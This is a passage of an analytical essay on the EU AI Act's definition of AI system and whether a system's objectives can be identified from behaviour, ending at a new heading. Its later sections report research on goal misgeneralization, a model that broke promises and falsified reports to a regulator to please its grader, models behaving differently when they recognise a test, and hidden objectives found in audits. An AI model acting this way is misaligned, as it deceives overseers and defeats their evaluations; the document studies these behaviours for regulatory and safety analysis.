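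US federal law changed in the opposite direction. According to Walker, a defence act for fiscal year 2019 described AI with phrases such as "acts like a human" and "thinks or learns". The National AI Initiative Act left these out and referred to "human-defined objectives" instead. Presidents Biden and Trump used that Act's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025.

Some of these documents are internally inconsistent. ISO/IEC 22989 requires "human-defined objectives" for an AI system but describes an AI agent as taking actions "to achieve its goals". The United Nations panel leaves objectives out of its definition of AI systems but describes an agent as a computer system that can "autonomously act towards achieving goals", so leaving them out does not mean the panel thinks AI systems have no goals.

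### Whether duties follow the wording

The texts that use "human-defined" require the least of developers. The National AI Initiative Act mainly coordinates the work of federal agencies, and the ISO and Chinese standards define terms. By contrast, the Colorado and California laws use "explicit or implicit" and specifically address developers. California's title includes the words "large developers". Colorado's law, as enacted in 2024, covers companies that create or substantially modify AI systems, and "deployers" that use high-risk systems for decisions on matters such as jobs, housing or credit. Deployers must manage risks, assess the system's impact and inform consumers.

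The comparison shows that legislators can leave out "human-defined" and still specify who has to act. It does not show that the newer wording makes a law stricter. Colorado's legislators wanted to prevent discrimination and Congress wanted federal agencies to share a definition, and these aims explain the difference better than the wording on objectives does. Colorado's law limits responsibility in another way, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a job applicant rejected by a biased system cannot sue under it. That limit comes from the enforcement provisions and would be the same under any definition of AI.

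"Human-defined" is also a poor way of identifying who is responsible, because it applies equally to the developer's engineers, the customer's managers, the people paid to rate answers and the users. If a system had to have human-defined objectives to count as AI, some systems could go unregulated, a loophole that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out in 2021.

States that join the Council of Europe's convention may face this difficulty if they try to restore the phrase. The convention's explanatory report allows them to specify the definition further in national law, but "without limiting its scope". A requirement that humans define the objectives would arguably exclude some systems.

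Salvaggio could answer that definitions affect how officials think before they write any duties. Comparing finished laws cannot rule this out, and the panel's report is too recent to show whether governments that adopt its definition will write weaker laws. However, specialists do not always notice which wording the AI Act has, which is some evidence against a strong effect. Removing "human-defined" cannot have made readers forget the people responsible if they believe the phrase is still in the Act. Sun and colleagues quote Article 3(1) correctly, but elsewhere they cite a 2024 article by Miriam Buiten for the claim that the Act refers to "human-defined objectives". Buiten's article appeared before the Act was officially published and probably describes the Commission's 2021 proposal. Custis likewise lists Article 3(1) among the texts that used the OECD's 2019 definition.

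Sun and colleagues also leave objectives out of their own proposed definition, which describes a machine-based system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs that influence its environment. They shortened the OECD's text to make it easier to read. Their paper is meant to clarify which company is responsible for what, and they focus on the difference between an AI model, meaning the trained parameters and their structure, and the complete system that a company builds around it.

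Sun and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected that the system violated people's privacy, Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. The company could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

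A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components of the application outside the model had elicited the material. Sun and colleagues' account of each dispute does not depend on what the system's objectives were or who defined them.

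## The view that the clause has no effect on what counts as an AI system

On this view, the clause excludes nothing, because any system that can infer has an objective of some kind. Whether the AI Act covers a product therefore depends on inference, a system's capacity to work out how to produce outputs from its inputs, and a regulator may not need to ask about the product's objectives. Someone who takes this view can leave open whether a system's objectives belong to people or to the machine.

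### Inference as the deciding element

In its guidelines, the European Commission calls inference a "key, indispensable condition" that separates AI systems from other systems, but it makes no such claim about objectives. Recital 12 of the Act also describes inference as a key characteristic of AI systems and excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people.

A system can infer during development, when it derives a model or an algorithm from data, or once finished, when it obtains an output from an input. The Commission thinks the words "infers how to generate outputs" refer to development. A filter that learns from labelled e-mails which words suggest spam infers in this sense. A filter that blocks every e-mail containing a word from a list an employee typed does not, although it has the same objective and may catch much of the same spam.

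The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued that conventional software may satisfy every element of the definition except inference, leaving inference as the element that distinguishes AI systems from other software. Poretschkin (2026) adopts this argument in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada argues that the objectives clause has a "limited exclusionary effect" because the word "or" means that either an explicit or an implicit objective is enough. Spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers that run entirely on human-defined rules satisfy the clause.

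Recital 12 supports the stronger conclusion that the clause cannot exclude anything that passes the test of inference. The recital lists two families of techniques that enable inference, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and both start from an objective or a task.

The most promising counterexample is software that groups chemical compounds by similarity to help find new drugs. Nobody tells the software which groups to find, and the Commission says that such systems look for patterns "without explicit guidance on what the outcome should be". But *k*-means, a common grouping method, has an explicit training target, which is to minimise the total squared distance between the items and the centres of their groups.

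### What the Commission excludes

The guidelines describe four kinds of software that can fall outside the definition:

- Systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as software that predicts network traffic in order to share out a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as databases, ordinary spreadsheets and dashboards that display sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly, as in a traditional chess program.
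- Simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

All of these have objectives, and the satellite software has a very precise one. The Commission's general reason for excluding such systems is their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It adds that long-established use may indicate "basic data processing", and that some prediction systems fall outside the definition because of their "performance".

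ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the argument from long use bizarre. It also points out that the Commission excludes optimisation software but gives optimising a cost function as an example of an explicit objective. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm commentary, also finds this exclusion odd, since many AI tools simply solve optimisation problems. If having a clear objective counted towards being AI, optimisation software would be one of the clearest cases.

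ICCL's other complaint is a problem for anyone who thinks that the capacity to infer alone determines what counts as an AI system. According to Recital 12, this capacity goes beyond basic data processing, but the Commission says that some optimisation systems can infer without going beyond basic data processing. The Commission seems to require a certain amount of inference, but does not say how much.

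### Six systems

The table applies the definition to six systems. All of them run on machines, produce outputs without a person controlling each one, and can affect something outside themselves, even if only a user's decision. Adaptiveness after deployment is optional, so only objectives and inference can determine which of the six count as AI systems. The Commission decided which ones count but did not classify most of their objectives, so the third column applies the Commission's test of whether someone encoded the objective directly.

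| System | Objective | Explicit or implicit? | The Commission's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet without AI functions | calculate the user's formulas | explicit, in the formulas | outside: it follows fixed instructions |
| Predictor that always gives the average past price | estimate a future price | implicit, because the code only says to take an average | outside: a basic statistical rule performs as well |
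| Minimax chess program | reach the position with the best score, and finally checkmate | explicit | outside: it applies predefined rules and need not learn from data |
| Spam filter | match the labels people gave to e-mails | explicit, in the training code | inside: it learns from labelled data |
| Medical expert system | identify the patient's illness | implicit in the rules | inside: it draws conclusions from doctors' encoded knowledge |
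| Language-model assistant | answer questions accurately | both: developers set targets, and training text may add others | inside: it learns from text |

The Commission excludes the chess program but includes the spam filter, although both have explicit objectives. It also excludes the price predictor but includes the medical expert system, although both have implicit objectives. Knowing which kind of objective a system has therefore doesn't help predict whether the Commission will count it as an AI system.

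The price predictor also shows that it can make little difference whether a system's objective is explicit. Suppose the past prices were 10, 12 and 17 euros. Their average is 13, and the squared errors from 13 are 9, 1 and 16, for a total of 26. A guess of 12 or 14 gives a total of 29, and for any set of prices, no single number gives a smaller total than the average. A programmer could therefore tell the software either to take the average or to find the number with the smallest total squared error. Only the second program has an explicit objective, but the two always make the same prediction. Both fall under the Commission's exclusion for systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match.

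One lawyer, Groß (2025), tries to use the clause to separate AI from other software. *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* suggests that rule-based systems can pursue only explicit goals, whereas AI systems can also have implicit ones acquired in training. The OECD's driving rule about red lights is a counterexample, because its objective of avoiding accidents is implicit. Even if Groß were right, rule-based systems would still satisfy the clause, because it accepts explicit objectives. Groß also doubts that the distinction works in practice, since an ordinary heating controller adjusts itself towards a target temperature.

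The classification of medical expert systems is less certain than it appears in the table. The Commission presents early ones as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. The difference is presumably not in their objectives, since both kinds are meant to help with medical decisions.

### The chess program

The chess program has the clearest objective of the six. A minimax program looks ahead at its own moves and the opponent's replies, and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A allows replies leading to scores of +3 and −5, while move B allows replies leading to +1 and 0. The worst score is −5 after A and 0 after B, so the program plays B. Everything it does serves a goal written in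 its code. A chess computer was also Dennett's original example of a machine that people can best predict by attributing goals to it.

The Commission nevertheless lists this program among its exclusions. The OECD lists game-playing systems among those with explicit objectives, and its 2024 post discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of symbolic AI. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, which are enough to make legal moves but not good ones. Its good moves came largely from its "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". Deep Blue was far more powerful than a simple minimax program, but both chose moves by searching ahead and scoring positions.

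Neither the OECD nor the Commission disputes that such programs have objectives. They differ over whether searching through possible moves is the kind of reasoning that makes a system AI. The Commission's position is inconsistent. It objects that the chess program need not learn from data, but neither does a medical expert system. It also names "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that enable inference, and minimax is a search method. Since the Commission says only that systems with a narrow capacity to infer "may" fall outside the definition, a court could well decide that a strong chess program is an AI system. To do so, it would have to treat search as inference, because the program's objective of winning would not settle the question.

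### Other ways of drawing the line

Several researchers dissatisfied with the definition have proposed their own tests, none of which relies only on whether a system has an objective. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor, and Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher, developed one of the earliest. They thought the definition's ambiguities made it almost impossible to distinguish AI from similar systems, according to the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024).

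Their "three-factor approach" became the European Law Institute's response to the Commission's consultation. As *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) describes it, an assessor considers how much data or specialist knowledge went into development, how far the system creates know-how while it operates, and how "formally indeterminate" its outputs are. A tax calculator scores low on the last factor because each set of figures has one correct answer, while a chatbot asked for a poem about a frog scores high because many answers are acceptable.

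An earlier version does mention goals. In *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU*, Wendehorst (2024) describes the second factor as the degree of goal-oriented optimisation or search at the time of use. A chess program would score high on this factor but low on indeterminacy, because the rules define exactly what winning is. But the factor measures how much a system searches in pursuit of a goal, so a program that looks up its opening moves in a table scores lower even though it has the same goal.

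Poretschkin instead grades systems by how far data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing about the method | taking an average |
| 1 | the numbers in a fixed formula | logistic regression |
| 2 | which of several prepared structures the system uses | automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | the structure itself | decision trees |
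| 4 | also the features in which the system represents its inputs | large language models |

To try out the scale, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same data on 150,000 borrowers. Both had the objective of predicting who would fall more than 90 days behind on payments. For one scorecard, an algorithm selected the variables and chose the income brackets and other dividing lines. For the other, people made these choices, and the data determined only the weights in a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The first scorecard reached Level 3 and the second Level 1. They predicted default almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, each rated the defaulter as the greater risk about 85 per cent of the time.

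Poretschkin leaves open where the legal threshold lies. If it is above Level 1, the AI Act covers the first scorecard but not the second, even though they have the same objective and nearly the same results. This could matter to borrowers, because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Linklaters expects that systems sophisticated enough for the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, but the second scorecard is a plausible exception. The scale does not cover logic- and knowledge-based systems, so it cannot be used to decide whether the chess program is an AI system.

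Villalobos-Quesada stays closer to the Act. The "Navigating the AI System Definition under the AI Act" (NAIS) framework turns each of the Commission's seven elements into questions, including two on objectives. An assessor asks whether people explicitly specified the system's objectives, and whether any others emerged from its design, training or surroundings. Villalobos-Quesada applied the questions to SPIDeRR, a system not yet in use that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Its explicit objective was to estimate that probability, and it had no implicit objectives.

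SPIDeRR therefore met the objectives element, and would also have met it if the answers had been reversed. The difficult elements were autonomy and inference. The system derived the weight of each symptom from data during development, but in use it only applies a fixed formula that a person could work out by hand. Villalobos-Quesada could not firmly conclude whether SPIDeRR is an AI system, partly because neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how to combine the seven elements.

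In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and engineers, compared legal and technical vocabulary in about ten hours of workshops, using robotic knees and ankles as their case. They accepted without doubt that a prosthesis has objectives, since it has goals for the tasks it must perform. They disagreed with the guidelines about other words. Engineers would call a device adaptive if it switches settings for stairs, even if it learns nothing new. "Performance" could mean either a system's accuracy or its behaviour, and "simple" and "basic" have no standard technical meaning.

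This is good evidence that objectives cause little trouble in deciding what counts as AI, but weaker evidence that the word "objective" is clear. One part of the prosthesis reduces the difference between the measured and desired torque at the joint. Another part uses a model trained on the movements of healthy people. The wearer wants to get up the stairs. Rossi and colleagues did not have to decide which of these is the system's objective, because any of them would satisfy the clause.

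### Words that exclude nothing

One objection is that legislators do not usually add words to a definition for no reason, so a court should look for a reading that gives the clause some effect. The adaptiveness element only partly answers this objection. The Commission accepts that it excludes nothing, but the Act says that a system "may" be adaptive and does not use "may" for objectives. Linklaters finds it unclear whether all the elements are mandatory, though its examples are autonomy and adaptiveness.

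The better answer to this view is that a phrase can have an effect without excluding anything. Suppose a law on opening hours defines a shop as premises that sell goods "for profit or for charity". Hardly any shop fails this condition. But because of the phrase, a charity can't argue that the law applies only to businesses, as it might well have done if the definition had mentioned only profit.

The clause can work in the same way for systems like ChatGPT, the OECD's example of a language model with implicit objectives. Deleting "human-defined" alone would have been less effective than adding "or implicit", because a provider could still have argued that "objectives" means stated objectives. The Council's 2022 wording, "a given set of objectives", would have allowed that argument.

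This effect exists only in comparison with the older wording or something like it. Leaving out objectives, as ICCL requested in 2021, would have blocked the same argument. CAIDP Europe, an organisation that campaigns on AI policy, proposed a definition without objectives. It also leaves out inference and covers machine-based systems that produce "predictions" or other outputs that can influence an environment, which would arguably include the price predictor. Dropping objectives from the Act's definition would probably not change any verdict in the table of six systems, but dropping inference could change several.

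If the clause is meant to keep systems within the definition, a court also has a reason not to interpret "objectives" too strictly. If the term required a stable goal that the system pursues with every user, a provider could claim that its chatbot has no objective because it argues for one side with one user and for the opposite side with the next. Accepting that claim would reopen the gap that the new wording closed.

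## Whether an objective can be identified from a system's behaviour

Accepting that a system has some objective is much easier than establishing which one. Suppose a program learns a video game in which it runs through levels from left to right, and in all 100 training levels a coin lies against the right-hand wall. After training, the program reaches the coin every time. Its objective could be to reach the coin or to reach the wall, because either would lead it to make the same moves. Watching it play more levels like these would not settle the question, so it would have to be tested on levels where the coin is away from the wall.

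Nobody could deduce this program's objective from its behaviour in the training levels, but a few new levels with the coin elsewhere might allow the kind of deduction that the European Commission suggests is possible for implicit objectives. Collecting a coin in a new level is weak evidence of coin-seeking, because a program heading for the wall will also collect some coins that lie in its way. If it does so in half of the new levels, while a coin-seeker collects every coin, each coin collected only doubles the odds in favour of coin-seeking, and five in a row multiply the odds by 32. A single level in which the program runs past a coin within easy reach is much more informative.

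### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal, and names "degeneracy" as a key issue because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because nothing the agent does could score better. Stuart Russell later advised the OECD.

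Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. The ambiguity between the coin and the wall matters more, but an observer can resolve it by watching the agent in enough different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a result of this kind for agents whose choices are partly random. Even perfect knowledge of such an agent's behaviour in one environment does not identify its reward, but its behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

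Such results depend on knowing how the agent's objectives determine its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

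Suppose the warehouse robot can take a parcel to a yellow forklift or a grey bin, and always chooses the forklift. It may assign 1 to the forklift and 0 to the bin and pick the higher number, or assign −1 to the forklift and 0 to the bin and pick the lower. Testing the robot in more warehouses cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same choice everywhere. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either, since a reward and its negative take about equally long to write down. An explanation that describes the robot's behaviour without giving it an objective may be simpler than both.

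Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that machines trying to learn what people want need assumptions about human planning that no observation can supply. A similar assumption is easier to defend for AI systems. A learned goal depends only on what behaviour brings about, so a robot that hated yellow and always did the opposite of what it wanted would still have the learned goal of reaching yellow. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a serious obstacle mainly for someone who thinks of an objective as a hidden wish that behaviour may fail to express.

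Even a known objective may not be enough to predict what a system will do, because its behaviour also depends on what it takes to be true. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to get the best average outcome. Working through their numbers, A succeeds with 40 per cent of ordinary patients and B with 60 per cent, so the AI chooses B. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. There are two ways the AI could understand the disease, both consistent with everything it has done and seen:

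| The AI's internal model | A succeeds | B succeeds | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Another possible model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who knows the AI's objective and has a complete record of its behaviour still cannot tell which treatment these patients will get. Bellot and colleagues also prove that a record of behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions in a new setting, and this is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the old one.

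### The CoinRun experiments

The coin example comes from experiments with the game CoinRun, first reported in 2021. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

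A later experiment shows that a count of successes can give a misleading impression of an agent's objective. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels with the coin at the right, then tested with the coin moved. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent ran straight past coins that it missed. On its own, the 59.13 per cent figure might suggest an agent that wants coins but is clumsy.

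The 2021 researchers tested whether the agent's objective was to reach the wall by building a wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. This showed that "reach the wall" was wrong, even though it had fitted all the earlier evidence, including the levels with the moved coin. "Move right" fits both the earlier and the new evidence, but a further test might rule it out too.

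Looking inside the system would have suggested a different objective. The agent had been trained together with a "critic", a component that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A regulator who examined only the critic would have concluded that the objective was to reach the wall, but the agent ran through the wall.

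Another of the 2021 experiments closely resembles the warehouse robot example. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although its training had given it no reason to prefer the colour to the shape.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a replication in which the coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to seek coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the problem to too few training situations in which the two goals require different behaviour. It proposes training that reduces the agent's worst shortfall instead of raising its average score, so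 that rare situations count for more. This makes the wrong goal less common but does not eliminate it.

The researchers knew what to vary because they had built the levels. Someone given only the finished agent would have had to guess that the coin's position mattered, rather than its colour, size or the background music.

### Measuring goals in language models

Several researchers have tried to quantify Dennett's test. Under one definition, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese therefore scores higher than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that this leaves the goal vague, because the mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, all of it or only the protein, now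 or later. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

The permeable wall is a partial answer to them. An experiment could settle whether the mouse would take cheese that it can eat only tomorrow, but there will always be more such questions to ask. For many purposes this matters little. A warehouse manager who wants to keep parcels off forklifts needs to know that the robot heads for yellow, but not which shades of yellow it prefers.

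How hard a system pursues a goal is a separate matter from which goal it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the former, as the share of its abilities that a model uses for a task people have given it:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, after taking any number of imprecise measurements. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow it to average 17 centimetres but it averages 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. Most of the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they stopped measuring too soon. A low score could reflect a competing goal or something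 more like laziness, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

Identifying a system's goal can be easy when there is a short list of possibilities. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers assigned motivations and belief systems to simulated agents. Using only the agents' actions, a classifier identified the motivations with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, but the belief systems with at most 34 per cent. The classifier chose among profiles that the researchers had written, and nobody has such a list for a system whose goals emerged in training.

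*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, and an examination of its internals. The model was told to move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids, a key opened a door on the route, and the model always fetched it. Other grids had a key but no door, and the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This is a plausible small example of an objective that arises from training data, as the Commission describes, and it competed with an explicit instruction.

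The researchers also trained a separate program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented itself and the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this map. Someone who saw only the moves might have attributed the errors to a wrong goal, when an inaccurate map was the more likely cause. However, simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves, so the model may not have been using the map that the researchers reconstructed.

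### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct evidence on how objectives change during training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, like the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker.

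To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks, because a capable model may disbelieve a statement in a prompt or recognise it as a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The conflict was necessary because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preferences may assume that everyone else shares them.

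Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the programming task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), compares an early and a late stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
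|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences increased, while the relative influence of users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. If later versions of the model had only learned the documents better, all of these comparisons should have shifted.

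To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, the grader's average pull was 86 percentage points for this model, compared with 33 for the original.

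The target throughout o3's training was a high score from the grader, but the degree to which the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about that score changed. An objective inferred from the early version would have been a poor guide to the late one. The CoinRun agent's learned goal departed from its training target, whereas o3 moved closer to its training target and further from its designers' purpose.

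The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it tested unfinished versions of o3 rather than the product OpenAI released. A finding of no difference would also be hard to interpret, because the invented documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs. The method also does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or want it to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. Distinguishing between these motivations would require another experiment.

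### Systems that recognise a test

Moving the coin helps identify the CoinRun agent's objective because the agent does not know it is being tested, but a language model may know. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that such a model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, and either would mislead an observer. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), when a model can tell it is being tested, a limited number of tests may be unable to single out its objective, even where standard inverse reinforcement learning methods would otherwise succeed.

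*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily act differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests. Because some models do act differently, an evaluator cannot assume that any given model behaves the same way outside a test.

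Access to a system's internals does not always make its objective easier to identify. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator examined 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. It did best with tools that needed no access to the internals and used a second model to devise varied prompts. Training data may be more useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and trained it not to reveal it. Several teams found the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data, while the team without the data failed to find it.

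### What a regulator could find out

How much a regulator could learn about an objective depends on what the company hands over.

| What the regulator has | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The finished product | whether a suspected objective still predicts behaviour when conditions change |
| Training data and reward code as well | the training target, and which features always occurred together in training and so need separating |
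| Earlier versions, and permission to retrain copies | whether the objective changed during training, and whether good behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader |
| The system's internal activity | clues to whether an error comes from a wrong goal or a wrong picture of the situation |

A regulator with access only to the product could test the warehouse robot with grey bins and yellow forklifts, and report that it heads for yellow in every condition tried. This finding would support the view that a system can have objectives of its own, provided that an objective is a pattern in what the system brings about. It would not justify saying that yellow is *the* objective, because tests rule out some candidates and leave an unknown number of others. The Commission's word "deduced" therefore suggests a certainty that these methods cannot give.

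The view that every objective belongs to a person is harder to defend, at least if "implicit" means "unstated". The CoinRun researchers could not have stated their agent's objective, because they needed a special wall to find out that the objective was not the wall. Their choices still caused the agent to have that objective, and different choices in 2 per cent of the levels would have made this less likely.

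This also gives some practical support to critics who fear that the clause hides the people responsible. Salvaggio's argument implies that a regulator should ask for the reward function and the training data. The Google DeepMind account suggests that this helps even when the regulator only wants to understand the system, because records of people's choices can be the quickest way to identify an objective that nobody intended.

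The difficulty of identifying objectives does not weaken the view that the clause has no effect on what counts as an AI system. Any objective satisfies the clause, so an authority could classify the CoinRun agent without knowing whether its objective was to reach the coin, the wall or something beyond the wall.

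## Whether any duty in the AI Act depends on the system's objectives

Once an authority has classified a product as an AI system, it can decide whether most duties in the AI Act apply without knowing the system's objectives. The Act relies mainly on the provider's intended purpose, and on risks and effects. Only the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people use the word "objective" in a sense that could include a system's own, and both also cover systems that have the relevant "effect" without that objective.

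### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the "promotional or sales materials and statements" and the technical documentation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act). An authority can therefore establish the intended purpose by reading these materials, without watching the system run. Because advertising counts, a provider cannot easily state a cautious purpose in the manual and promise customers more.

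Intended purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. One route into the category is for AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, including systems that the provider intends as safety components. The other is a list of uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A system on that list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the provider intends it for "a narrow procedural task", but not if it profiles people. The Commission can add uses to the list after considering eleven criteria. These start with intended purpose and include the system's autonomy, the harm it has already caused and how easily people can reverse its outcomes, but they do not include the system's objectives.

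Once a system is high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it for its intended purpose, and to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Suppose the warehouse robot is high-risk and a firm uses it as the manual directs. If the robot leaves a heavy parcel on a yellow forklift, nobody has misused it, so this is a risk of intended use. The provider must address the risk if it was foreseeable or if monitoring after the sale reveals it. This duty is the same whether the robot heads for yellow because of a learned goal or a camera fault.

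Testing must likewise show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A robot tested only with yellow bins would pass, but that test would be hard to defend under Article 10, which requires training and testing data to reflect the intended setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. If the provider's manual specifies "indoor warehouses" and many warehouses have grey bins, the provider should probably test with grey bins. The rules on intended purpose can therefore lead to tests that reveal a learned goal, even though the rules do not mention one.

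Human oversight is also tied to the intended purpose. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and to stop the system. Since "performance" in the Act refers to the intended purpose, a supervisor compares the robot's behavior with its manual. Lasser-Chere and colleagues object to the requirement that overseers "properly understand" a system, but Article 14 applies those words to the system's capacities and limitations, not its aims.

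A system might also acquire a new goal after the sale. The Act covers this under "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This conclusion depends on whether the provider can trace changes in behaviour, so it applies even if the provider shows that the agent's goals have stayed the same.

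None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

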